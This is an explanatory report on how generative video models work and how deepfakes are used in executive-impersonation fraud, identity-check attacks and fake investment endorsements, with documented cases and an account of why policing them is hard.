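# Synthetic video in financial fraud and fake news, and why it is hard to police

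## What synthetic video is and what policing it involves

Synthetic video is video that a generative AI model has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic video, sound or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Most synthetic video is harmless, and people use it for advertisements, music videos and jokes. Police, banks and newsrooms have become involved because of two misuses. Fraudsters use synthetic video to get money by impersonating someone the victim trusts, such as a company's finance director or a famous investor. Others use it to fabricate news, such as an explosion that did not happen or a speech that nobody gave.

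### Kinds of misleading video

To make a fully generated clip, a person types a description or supplies a photograph to serve as the first frame, and a model produces the whole video and usually the sound. If the clip shows a recognisable person, it is a deepfake. The term does not cover a generated clip of an anonymous crowd running from a flood, though such a clip may mislead just as many people.

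A face swap replaces the face of a person in a video with someone else's and leaves the body and the room unchanged. Lip-sync alteration changes only the mouth and the voice in real footage, such as a television interview. This suits fraud well because the studio, the suit and the gestures are genuine, and a suspicious viewer who looks up the interview will find that it took place.

In live impersonation, software alters the caller's face, and often the voice, during a video call, so the impostor can answer questions and respond to doubts. The victim has no file to show an expert and usually has to decide within minutes.

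Ordinary footage with a false caption deceives people in much the same way as a generated clip, but involves no AI. For example, somebody posts film of an old war, or a scene from a video game, as this morning's news. This limits what examining the picture can achieve, because even a perfect detector of synthetic video would correctly classify the old war film as real.

These terms are better for classifying videos than for classifying software, because the same commercial service can now generate a scene from a sentence, extend a clip that the user uploads, or change only the background of existing footage.

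### How a generator makes a clip

A generator is a model that makes video from text, a still image or other reference material. Most current generators work by diffusion: they start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. LTX-2, from Lightricks, is a useful example because its developers published both its design and its weights, the files needed to run it. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model turns a written prompt into a clip with sound.

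Raw video is too bulky to work on directly, so the developers first train an encoder, a program that compresses a clip into a much smaller grid of numbers. Each cell of the grid represents a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. A second encoder compresses sound into units of 128 numbers, each covering about a twenty-fifth of a second. The developers then compress a large number of clips that have written descriptions, add noise to them, and train the main network to recover the clean version from the noisy one.

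To make a new clip, the program fills a grid with noise. A language model (LTX-2 uses Google's Gemma 3) converts the prompt into numbers, and the main network removes the noise a little at a time, using these numbers at every layer. At each step, it computes one result with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which keeps the clip close to what the user asked for.

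The network generates sound and picture together, using a stream of 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for the picture and one of 5 billion for the sound. The streams exchange information at every layer, matched by time, which makes a generated speaker's lip movements fit the words. HaCohen and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture were linked most strongly to the sound. The links followed a moving vehicle in one scene and concentrated on the speaker's lips in close-up speech. Once the noise is removed, decoders turn the two grids back into frames and a soundtrack.

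The procedure is nearly the same when it starts from a photograph. Usually the encoder compresses the photograph, the program uses the result as the first frame without adding noise, and the network generates the remaining frames to match. A single portrait from a company website is therefore enough source material.

### Why consistency was the hard part

Thirty seconds of video at 24 frames a second, the standard rate in cinema, contains 720 pictures and a soundtrack, compared with one picture in a photograph. Each frame in full high definition has about 2 million pixels, so the clip has about 1.5 billion. A soundtrack at LTX-2's rate of 24,000 samples a second adds 720,000 numbers for each audio channel.

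More computers can handle the volume of data in a video, but keeping the frames consistent was a harder problem. An image generator that runs once for each of 720 frames on the prompt "a woman in a red coat crosses a street" will produce a different woman in a different coat each time. Generating each frame from the previous one avoids this, but small errors accumulate, and after some seconds the coat has a new collar and the face has become someone else's. Viewers became familiar with the resulting faults, such as flickering backgrounds, merged fingers, and objects that disappeared when something passed in front of them.

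Current generators largely avoid this by removing noise from all the frames of a clip at once. Each cell of the grid has a position in time as well as in space, and the network can compare the coat in the first second with the coat in the ninth while both are still half noise. These comparisons take a lot of computation. If every cell attends to every other, doubling the length of a clip quadruples the number of comparisons, which is one reason companies still sell generated video in pieces of 15 or 30 seconds.

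The fault has shrunk in Google's newest model. Google promises "less visual drift or morphing across motion and camera transitions" (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). This is the company's own description, and "less" implies that some remains. In one Google demonstration, described in *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the system made a continuous 15-second shot from one photograph of a fashion model and pictures of three outfits. The fashion model turned a full circle and remained the same person.

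### What was available in late 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports that the model makes 30 seconds of video with sound in a single pass, up from 15 for its predecessor, and that users can extend a clip repeatedly until it runs for several minutes. They can also edit a chosen moment by its timestamp. Seedance 3.0 may follow soon. *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (TechNode, 2026) takes the date from a filmmaker's social media post, and ByteDance has not confirmed the plan.

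Google announced its current model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, on 5 November, with longer clips and a 30 per cent lower price (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). It still offers an older generator, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1*. 凤凰网科技 reported that the new price is 7 cents a second in 720p, so a 15-second clip costs $1.05. Oberoi found that free users could make 15-second clips in Google Vids, the company's video editor.

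Prices have fallen elsewhere too. Sand.ai, a Chinese start-up, released MAGI-2 in late November. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reported that the model came first in an image-to-video ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The same article put the cost of a 30-second clip in full high definition at 15 yuan, about two US dollars. At that price, the cost of making a video hardly matters to anyone planning a fraud or a hoax.

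Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the maker's control, trailed the commercial services until recently. When HaCohen and colleagues published LTX-2 in January 2026, they described two of the best-known open models, Alibaba's Wan 2.1 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo, as silent. On 3 August, the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of H3, which produces video with stereo sound, according to 第一财经's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026). The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that H3 ranked first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, and that no open model had led a video ranking before. Open models can also be fast on powerful hardware. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, Corvoysier (2026) ran LTX-2.5, the successor to LTX-2, on half of a high-end AI server, with access provided by Amazon's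 cloud division. Excluding loading time, it took 22 to 23 seconds to make ten seconds of video and sound, which is fast enough for any recorded fake but too slow for a conversation.

| Model and maker | Released (2026) | Clip from one request | Reference material it accepts | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, ByteDance | 31 July | up to 30 s | 30 images, 10 video clips, 10 audio clips | closed | ByteDance Seed |
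| H3, MiniMax | 3 August (weights) | 4 to 15 s | 9 images, 3 video clips, 3 audio clips | open, except two modules | The Decoder |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Google | 5 November | 3 to 15 s | images, audio, video clips of up to 3 s | closed | 凤凰网科技 |
| MAGI-2, Sand.ai | late November | 30 s in the maker's demonstration | 20 files of any kind | opening planned | 量子位 |

Reference material matters as much as length, because a user can supply photographs and a voice recording to request a video of a specific banker, rather than describing "a middle-aged banker" in a text prompt.

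### The short life of the Sora app

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed a video model called Sora in February 2024 and launched an app of the same name in September 2025. Users typed a prompt, received a short clip and shared it in a feed like TikTok's. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people with an invitation could make about five 10-second clips a day, and subscribers who paid $200 a month could make clips of up to 25 seconds. The app soon reached the top of Apple's download chart in the United States.

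Sora users made clips of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers behaving absurdly, and advocacy groups and academics warned about convincing deepfakes and nonconsensual sexual images. OpenAI restricted clips of public figures only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, AP reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

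On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, citing commercial reasons. A spokesperson told Engadget, for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. New downloads had fallen by 32 per cent in December. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, and its daily users had dropped to less than half of a peak of about a million. Disney withdrew from a deal to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to switch off the app and website on 26 April and the API, through which other companies' software used the model, on 24 September.

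The closure took away an easy and popular way to make fakes of famous people, and a feed built to spread them. It did not remove clips that users had already saved and posted elsewhere, and it barely reduced the supply of new ones. Sora's best model ranked 19th for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis at the time, well behind models from ByteDance, Google, xAI and the Chinese service Kling. The closure also removed a company that had responded to complaints, though late. The estates could write to OpenAI, which could change what its servers produced.

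Developers don't have that control over models with open weights. If MiniMax shut its website, every downloaded copy of H3 would still work. MiniMax said it opened the weights partly so that users could more easily build customised versions. That helps film studios, but it also helps people who want a version without restrictions.

### Policing as five jobs

"Policing" here covers much more than the work of the police. It comes to five jobs, which fall to different people:

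1. Setting limits at the generator, so that the service refuses, for example, to animate a photograph of a real person. This is the maker's job.
2. Recognising a fake from its pictures and sound, by eye or with detection software.
3. Marking the origin of a clip when someone makes it, with a hidden signal that software can read later (a watermark) or a signed record attached to the file. Google puts its own watermark, SynthID, in every clip from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.
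4. Removing copies, which means finding the same clip again after people have trimmed it, cropped it or added captions.
5. Stopping the harm even if the fake is believed. A bank delays a payment, or an employee rings the director back on a number the company already had.

Limits on a video generator do have an effect when a company runs the model itself. SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing project, ranked image-to-video models in October 2026 and gave zero for every task that a model would not complete. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) lists Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6 among the models that lost marks through restrictions on real people, content review or caps on clip length. MiniMax's H3 came first with 71.46 points, ahead of Gemini with 67.38 and Seedance with 64.63. The published scores do not separate safety refusals from caps on length, so they cannot show how many points each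 model lost through caution. But refusing fewer tasks raises a model's score in a ranking of this kind.

Many people assume that video is harder to police than still images, and their reasons are plausible. Video contains far more material to examine, and moving pictures with a voice may convince people more readily than a photograph. Platforms also compress uploaded video heavily, which removes fine traces that detection software might have used. A clip can also be shortened or spliced into another, which makes copies harder to find.

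But the length and sound of a video could also help people detect fakes. The maker of a fake 30-second clip has to get 720 frames right and match the lips to the sound, while a checker needs to find only one mistake. A longer clip also has more room for a watermark to repeat. However, more frames also mean more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one real frame in a hundred would flag about seven frames in a genuine 30-second clip.

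The last of the five jobs may not depend on the medium. Calling a known number to check a request for money works equally well whether the request arrived by letter, photograph or video. But live video may leave the victim with no wish to call, because they believe they have just seen the person's face.

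## Impersonation on live video calls

Fraudsters posed as chief executives by letter, telephone and email long before synthetic video existed. They usually pick an employee who can approve large payments but seldom meets the chief executive, and ask for a secret and urgent transfer. Synthetic video adds a meeting in which the employee sees the boss's face. Sometimes an impostor sits in front of a camera while software replaces his face in real time, but in the best-documented company cases the fraudsters made the video beforehand and played it into the meeting.

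### From first message to discovery

The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) gives the date of each step in a fraud on the finance director of a multinational company.

Before the call, and without the victim's knowledge, fraudsters collect recordings of the people they mean to imitate and work out who can approve a payment. Recordings are easy to find because executives give interviews and appear in company videos. In the Arup case, described below, Hong Kong police said the material came from YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

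On 24 March 2025 the finance director received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as his company's chief financial officer. The sender told him to contact a partner at a law firm and to join a video conference two days later about restructuring the regional business. The supposed lawyer then phoned him, stressed that the project was confidential and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement kept him from discussing the restructuring with colleagues, who might have told him they had not heard of it. The lawyer also seemed to be a second, independent source, but he worked for the same fraudsters.

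Prosecutors in New York describe the same two roles, a chief executive and an outside lawyer, in an indictment unsealed on 5 November 2026. They accuse three men of taking part in a scheme that stole about $129 million from businesses around the world. No court has yet tested the allegations. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that they targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half.

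The indictment in that case describes a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", according to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*. Prosecutors say one defendant used it when he posed as a lawyer. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed a non-disclosure agreement, the script's answer was that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet. An employee who heard this would find it awkward to check with a colleague. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so anyone who looked up the name would have found it.

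On 25 March the fraudsters brought the finance director's conference forward to that day, which left him less time to mention it to anyone. On Zoom he saw deepfakes of his chief executive and others. Police did not say in their account whether these were recordings. The next day he sent more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore, which the fraudsters controlled. They moved about US$494,000 of the money to banks in Hong Kong.

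On 27 March the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, and he realised what had happened. He alerted HSBC, which told the police's Anti-Scam Centre. On 28 March police in Hong Kong froze the money that had arrived there, and Singapore police seized the rest in the local account. If the fraudsters had stopped after the first payment, they would probably have had time to move the money out of reach.

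### The Arup case

In January 2024, fraudsters used a video conference to steal HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London design and engineering firm, without breaking into its computer systems. Police announced the case in February but did not name the company. In May, Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that an Arup spokesperson confirmed the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

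The South China Morning Post's *'Everyone looked real'* dates the first message to mid-January. It appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and said the company had to carry out a secret transaction. The recipient, a finance worker in Hong Kong, had doubts. According to China Daily (2024), his suspicions waned when he joined the conference and saw the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

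The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported from the police briefing that four to six other people were on the call, some of whom resembled head office finance staff the employee recognised. The fake chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, then ended it abruptly. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week. He discovered the fraud when he contacted head office, and police received a report on 29 January.

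Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent of police, told reporters in February that the fraudsters had recorded the videos for the call in advance and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature, gave the same account in June. By then investigators believed that the fraudsters had built the conference from downloaded public video clips and voice recordings. After giving their instructions, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message, where they could answer questions without showing a face.

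The Standard reported that the fraudsters asked the employee to introduce himself briefly and gave him no other chance to take part. This was clever because a recording can continue after an introduction without responding to it, and the victim still has the experience of speaking in a meeting.

The police statements show that the group conference was prerecorded. The fraudsters also contacted other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video conferences, The Standard reported in a second article. Police have not said whether the one-to-one calls were prerecorded too, though a recording is harder to pass off as live when the only other person on the call expects an answer.

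Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police's cybercrime bureau, explained why nobody noticed the silence. Employees do not usually interrupt their superiors, and the fraudsters made them less likely to do so by claiming to be busy and leaving as soon as they had given their orders. Plenty of genuine meetings with senior managers go the same way, so a recording of a boss giving instructions looks much like a live call.

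The same method worked on a smaller scale a few months later. On 20 May 2024, according to the Hong Kong government, an employee of a multinational trading company joined a nearly half-hour video conference with a fake chief financial officer. The fraudsters obtained nearly HK$4 million. Police believed they had altered publicly available videos and played them during the meeting.

Recording the video in advance also lets fraudsters discard any take in which the fake face slips and use software that is far too slow for a live conversation.

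### A fake government meeting in Singapore

In a 2026 case in Singapore, fraudsters impersonated several government officials on a video call. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), a businessman first received a WhatsApp message that showed the profile photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, and invited him to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. An email in the Secretary's name asked for urgent funding because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. The email included what looked like an official letter of guarantee, with the prime minister's signature and a promise that the government would repay the money within 15 business days. The businessman signed a non-disclosure agreement.

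He then joined a Zoom conference. The Singapore Police Force later obtained the footage and analysed it in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The supposed participants included Singapore's president and prime minister, representatives of its central bank, the Canadian foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and people from the investment company BlackRock. The fraudsters introduced the victim as one of the private-sector guests. After the officials gave a briefing on the strait, a deepfake of the prime minister made closing remarks and acknowledged the victim's attendance.

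That acknowledgement must have been prepared specially for him. At 2026 prices for generated video, adding a personal line for each victim costs very little, and it makes it much harder to tell that the video is a recording.

In the footage, the speech did not match the speakers' lips, the background was distorted, and something partly covered the Zoom logo. All the sound came through a single account, whichever official appeared to be talking. Police concluded that the fraudsters had laid false speech over prerecorded videos of the officials. But the officers knew the footage was fake, while the victim had joined the call to hear about an international crisis after receiving a letter that seemed to carry the prime minister's signature.

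The request for money came by email before the meeting, and a fake lawyer pressed it afterwards. According to police, nobody on the video call asked for money. The call served to make the papers believable. The victim sent at least S$4.9 million to a company bank account in several transfers. He later suspected something was wrong, and on 14 May he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who told him there had been no such meeting.

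Police believe that the scammers chose business people who had dealt with government officials before and would find such an invitation flattering, not absurd. In SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister's Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026), Victor Keong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, adds that senior executives are used to deciding quickly when the national interest is at stake. This is a plausible reading of one case, and it fits poorly with the idea that such frauds work mainly on timid junior staff.

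### When the face really is live

A recorded meeting can deceive a victim only while the victim has little to say. Romance fraud depends on conversation, and a ring in Hong Kong used live impersonation for it. In October 2024 police raided an industrial unit in the Hung Hom district and arrested 27 people. RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024) reports that police estimated the losses at more than HK$360 million, about US$46 million, and that the ring had operated for over a year.

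The Standard reported that the victims were mostly men from India, Singapore and Malaysia. The scammers, also mostly men, approached them on social media with generated pictures of women. The ring trained its staff. During video calls, the scammers used software that changed their faces and voices as they spoke, according to Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024). Once a victim trusted the woman on the screen, the scammers steered him towards a cryptocurrency investment. The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* reports that the ring allegedly recruited six university graduates to set up the fake trading platforms.

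Someone who doubts that a stranger they met online is real will sensibly ask for a video call. Synthetic video let the ring agree to one and ease doubts that messages could not.

Live face replacement software swaps the impostor's face for the target's during the call. For each camera frame, the software finds the face and marks the positions of features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. A neural network then draws the target's face with the impostor's expression and at the same angle. The software blends this face into the frame, matches its colour to the surrounding skin, and passes the result to the meeting program as if it came from the camera. A separate program converts the impostor's voice.

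At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and software that cannot alter frames that quickly has to skip some, so the picture stutters. Converting the voice also takes time, because the program needs a short stretch of sound before it can change it, and the picture has to wait for the sound if the lips are to match. The impostor's replies therefore arrive slightly late, but a poor connection has the same effect, so a delay alone does not prove that a call is fake.

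Live software also has to keep the video consistent by comparing each frame only with earlier ones, because the impostor has not yet made the later movements, whereas generators can work on all the frames of a clip together.

Head turns cause trouble because a face in profile shows only one eye and half the mouth. Pictures of most executives facing a camera are easy to find, but there are usually fewer in profile. The edge of the replaced area also runs along the nose and jaw in profile, where a mismatch stands out against the background. Lighting is difficult because a lamp to one side casts shadows that fit the impostor's nose and cheekbones, and the software has to redraw them for a differently shaped face. When a hand or a pencil passes in front of the face, the software has to work out which parts of the picture belong to the object and leave them unchanged.

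Most official advice exploits these weaknesses. The Hong Kong government recommends asking the caller to turn their head in each direction, Prakash suggests asking them to change the light source or pick up a pencil, and Tyler Chan suggested having people cover part of their faces. All of this advice dates from 2024, and developers have good reason to remove the faults it relies on. Failing a test is still suspicious, but a caller with better software may pass. The tests are also socially awkward, since an employee may have to ask the chief executive to hold up a pencil. They would have worked well on the Arup call, where the fake participants could not have responded to any request.

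Some company frauds may also involve live replacement. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*, issued with the country's central bank and its cyber security agency, concerns fraudsters who pose as executives of the victim's own company. Finextra quotes the authorities as describing the calls as live-streamed and believing that the scammers had altered their own appearances. This sounds like face replacement, but the belief is tentative, and a recording played into a Zoom meeting can look live to the viewer, so the romance ring remains the clearer example.

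### What the video adds

The largest single theft discussed here needed no video. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (Avico, 2026), the pretext was that Intesa risked missing a deal abroad, could not make the transfers alone for practical reasons, and needed Fideuram's treasury to make them urgently.

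A caller, apparently a senior partner at a prominent law firm, then confirmed the instruction by telephone. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the fraudsters had cloned the lawyer's voice with AI. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) also mentions emails. Molesini told his finance department to arrange the payments, and €95 million (about $108 million) left the bank, mostly for accounts in China and Hong Kong.

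Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. They recovered roughly €53 million. Reuters' sources put the missing sum at about €36 million, which leaves some €6 million of the total unaccounted for. Prosecutors in Milan are investigating a foreign national. Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

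| Case | Reported sum | What the victim saw or heard | What exposed the fraud | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | HK$200 million | recorded group conference | employee contacted head office | Hong Kong government; The Standard |
| Romance ring, Hong Kong, to October 2024 | over HK$360 million, many victims | live face and voice replacement | police investigation | RTHK; Dark Reading |
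| Finance director, Singapore, March 2025 | over US$499,000, withheld or seized | group conference, live or recorded unknown | a second demand for money | Singapore Police Force |
| Fideuram, Italy, February 2026 | €95 million, over half recovered | messages, emails and a cloned voice | bank noticed irregular transfers | Reuters; Il Post |
| Businessman, Singapore, May 2026 | at least S$4.9 million | recorded group conference | victim contacted the real official | Singapore Police Force |

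The best evidence that video matters comes from Arup, where the employee distrusted the message until he saw familiar faces on the call. He may have had reason to stress how convincing the meeting was, but his account makes sense. Someone who objects during a video conference has to contradict a group of colleagues who seem to accept what the boss is saying, whereas on a telephone call there is only one voice to contradict.

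But the same sequence works without video. At Fideuram, the lawyer's voice confirmed a doubtful message through what seemed to be another channel, as the video conference did at Arup. According to the American prosecutors, the group always tried to imitate the chief executive's voice but only sometimes the face. Business email fraud, an older method, needs no imitated voice or face. Fintech News Singapore reports that two such frauds targeted companies in Singapore for more than US$40 million combined at about the time of the fake government meeting.

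The sums stolen don't show whether video makes fraud more effective, because they depend mainly on how much the victim has authority to send. A bank chairman can move more money than a branch employee, with or without video. A fair comparison would need to count the people fraudsters approached with and without video, and the share of each group who paid. Police files lack these figures because people who hang up on a suspicious call seldom report it. The files do suggest that video fraud was still rare in 2024, when Hong Kong police received three cases involving deepfakes and 9,204 of telephone deception, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, a reply to the legislature in February 2025. The deepfake count may be too low, since some victims may never have realised that the video was synthetic.

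The company and government frauds in the table came to light because someone reached the real person or became suspicious of the money, never because of a flaw in the picture. The same happened at a New York investment firm that the American group allegedly targeted in October 2024. Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that an employee had already authorised a $2.85 million transfer when the operations department stopped it. Brinsa points out that prosecutors do not explain what prompted the department to act, and that a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same method a month later.

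Video lets fraudsters hold a meeting, which they could hardly do with still images, but it does not make the payment any harder to stop. Stills also played a part in the Singapore case, where the first message relied on a profile photograph of the Cabinet Secretary that anyone could have copied without AI.

### Deceiving an identity check

Some fraudsters use synthetic video to try to fool identity-checking software. Banks and lenders that accept customers online commonly ask applicants to photograph an identity document and then take a picture or short video of their own face. The software compares the face with the document and runs a liveness check, which tries to establish that a living person is in front of the camera and may ask the applicant to blink or turn their head. With a stolen identity document and a matching synthetic face, a criminal can try to open an account or borrow money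 in someone else's name.

Impersonation attacks take two broad forms. In a presentation attack, the criminal holds something up to the camera, such as a photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the criminal replaces the camera's signal with synthetic video, so the checking software receives the fake directly. Injected video lacks the usual signs of a screen or mask, such as reflections and flat surfaces, because no camera has filmed one. Defenders then have to check whether the signal came from a camera, as well as whether the face looks real.

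Much of what made the Arup fraud work is ineffective against automated identity checks. A caller's seniority or claim to be busy has no effect on software. Software can also require any applicant to turn their head, which an employee might be embarrassed to ask. But it will not notice when a familiar customer seems different. Criminals can also easily try again after a failure, whereas an employee who has seen through one false director will warn the rest of the office.

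The Hong Kong government describes a case of this kind, the first involving AI face-swapping that its police solved. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a syndicate allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans from finance companies. The case involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost. Police arrested nine people in August 2023, including the suspected mastermind. They found the syndicate through their own intelligence work, which is unsurprising because people whose identities have been stolen may not know that a loan exists.

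Official counts and industry estimates of such fraud differ widely. The legislator whose question prompted the government's reply cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold annual rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024, and the highest rate of deepfake identity fraud in financial technology in the Asia-Pacific region. The government answered that police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases since the start of 2023, and that only the loan syndicate's case had involved an attack on identity checks.

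Both could be right, because companies that sell or run identity checks can count the attempts their software blocks, while police count the crimes that are reported or that officers uncover. A tenfold rise also means little without the starting number. The most useful figure would be the share of synthetic applicants who get through, but a lender cannot calculate it from its own records alone, because the fakes that succeeded are recorded as ordinary customers.

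Live face replacement removes part of the advantage that video has over photographs in identity checks. A lender that accepts a single still photograph can be fooled by a picture copied from social media. Asking the applicant to move on video makes that trick much harder, but an impostor using live face replacement can turn and blink on request while appearing to have the customer's face.

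## Fake endorsements in investment adverts

A fake endorsement is a recording that appears to show a trusted public figure recommending an investment. Fraudsters show it to as many people as possible on social media and wait for a few to respond, whereas they prepare a fake video meeting to convince one employee. Viewers don't expect a minister in an advert to answer questions, so the fraudsters don't need live face replacement. Most victims are private individuals using their own savings, with no finance department that might query the payment.

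### Seventeen months of payments

In November 2026 a 63-year-old man in Kozhikode, a district of Kerala, India, told police that he had lost ₹14,108,585 (about 1.41 crore, or roughly US$150,000) to a fake trading platform. Madhyamam's *സൈബർ തട്ടിപ്പ്; മുൻ പ്രവാസി ബിസിനസുകാരന് നഷ്ടമായത് 1.4 കോടി* (2026) gives this sum and describes him as a businessman who had lived abroad. He had seen a Facebook video in which Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, seemed to promise attractive returns from online trading. According to the police account in *Senior citizen loses Rs 1.41 cr in fake online trading scheme* (Senjo, 2026), he believed the video, clicked the link beside it and followed the fraudsters' instructions.

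Sitharaman is an obvious choice for this kind of fraud because she presents the national budget in a long televised speech, which provides plenty of clear footage of her talking about money. A lip-synced version of such a speech may show little that looks suspicious. Finance ministers do not normally recommend trading websites, but a viewer who recognises her face may not stop to consider that.

The man made 30 transfers, averaging about ₹470,000 each, between 6 June 2025 and 4 November 2026. He sent the money from two bank accounts to accounts that the fraudsters supplied. Although the video can explain why he clicked the link, it probably doesn't explain why he kept paying for seventeen months.

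Frauds that use fake endorsements follow much the same course as cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes. The fraudsters usually make contact through an advert, a text message or a dating app, then move the conversation to a messaging service, where they often add the victim to a group of supposed experts. The victim sends money to a fake trading platform that displays profits, and the fraudsters may offer a loan so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

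The profits are only numbers on a page that the fraudsters control, so they can be any size. Large profits also make the final fees seem reasonable, because somebody who believes that an account holds ₹30 million may well pay ₹500,000 to release it. The man in Kozhikode received neither the promised returns nor the money he had put in.

Police in the same district received similar complaints that week. A 45-year-old woman lost ₹4.92 million after seeing a fake Facebook video of the same minister, according to the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026). An elderly couple lost ₹300,000 to an AI-generated video of the minister before bank staff intervened to prevent further losses, according to the Malayalam news channel Manorama News (2026). In Bengaluru, a businessman lost ₹766,000 after a fake video of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi reports.

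The Indian government's press bureau debunked a deepfake of Sitharaman in July 2026, according to Organiser's *Fact Check* (2026), though it may not have been the same clip. The man in Kozhikode had been paying for more than a year by then, and he kept paying for another three months. A public correction works best on people who have not yet clicked the link. Someone who already sees profits on the screen has a strong reason to think the correction is about some other video.

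Fraudsters can also target people who have already lost money through "recovery scams", which the FBI warns about, by offering to get the stolen money back for a fee. Sean Evans, who sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in a federal court in California in November 2026, says that cryptocurrency scam adverts on Facebook cost him his life savings of $800,000. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also claims Meta directed scam victims towards adverts for fake recovery services. No court has tested these claims. They concern who saw the adverts, so they would apply equally whether the adverts used deepfakes, photographs or plain text.

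### How scam adverts pass review

Facebook sells advertising space by auction. Automated systems check adverts and advertisers, and the highest bidder does not always win, because Facebook also adjusts bids based on what it knows about the advertiser. Much of what the public knows about this process comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained and reported on in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles, which won a prize in 2026.

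Before an auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned the advertiser only if that probability was at least 95 per cent. Below that level, a likely fraudster could still advertise but had to pay more to win, an arrangement Meta called a "penalty bid".

Suppose the software gives each of a thousand advertisers a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and its estimates are accurate. About 900 of them are fraudsters, but Meta bans none because they all fall below its threshold. Meta could reasonably want to avoid banning the other 100 by mistake, since some may be small businesses that depend on Facebook for customers. But it could also suspend all thousand until they proved who they were, which would delay honest businesses somewhat and hinder fraudsters much more.

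The same caution helps short-lived accounts, because the software has less evidence about a new account than about one with years of complaints and is less likely to reach the 95 per cent threshold. Meta also blocked advertisers based on strikes. A small advertiser had to be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document. Some large customers could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Fraudsters can avoid the limit by abandoning each account after a few strikes.

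Making many versions of a clip also helps fraudsters get past Meta's checks. A new voice track, a different caption or a tighter crop turns a video that Meta has already rejected into a different file, and altered copies are hard to match to the original. At Google's price in November 2026, a hundred 15-second clips would cost $105.

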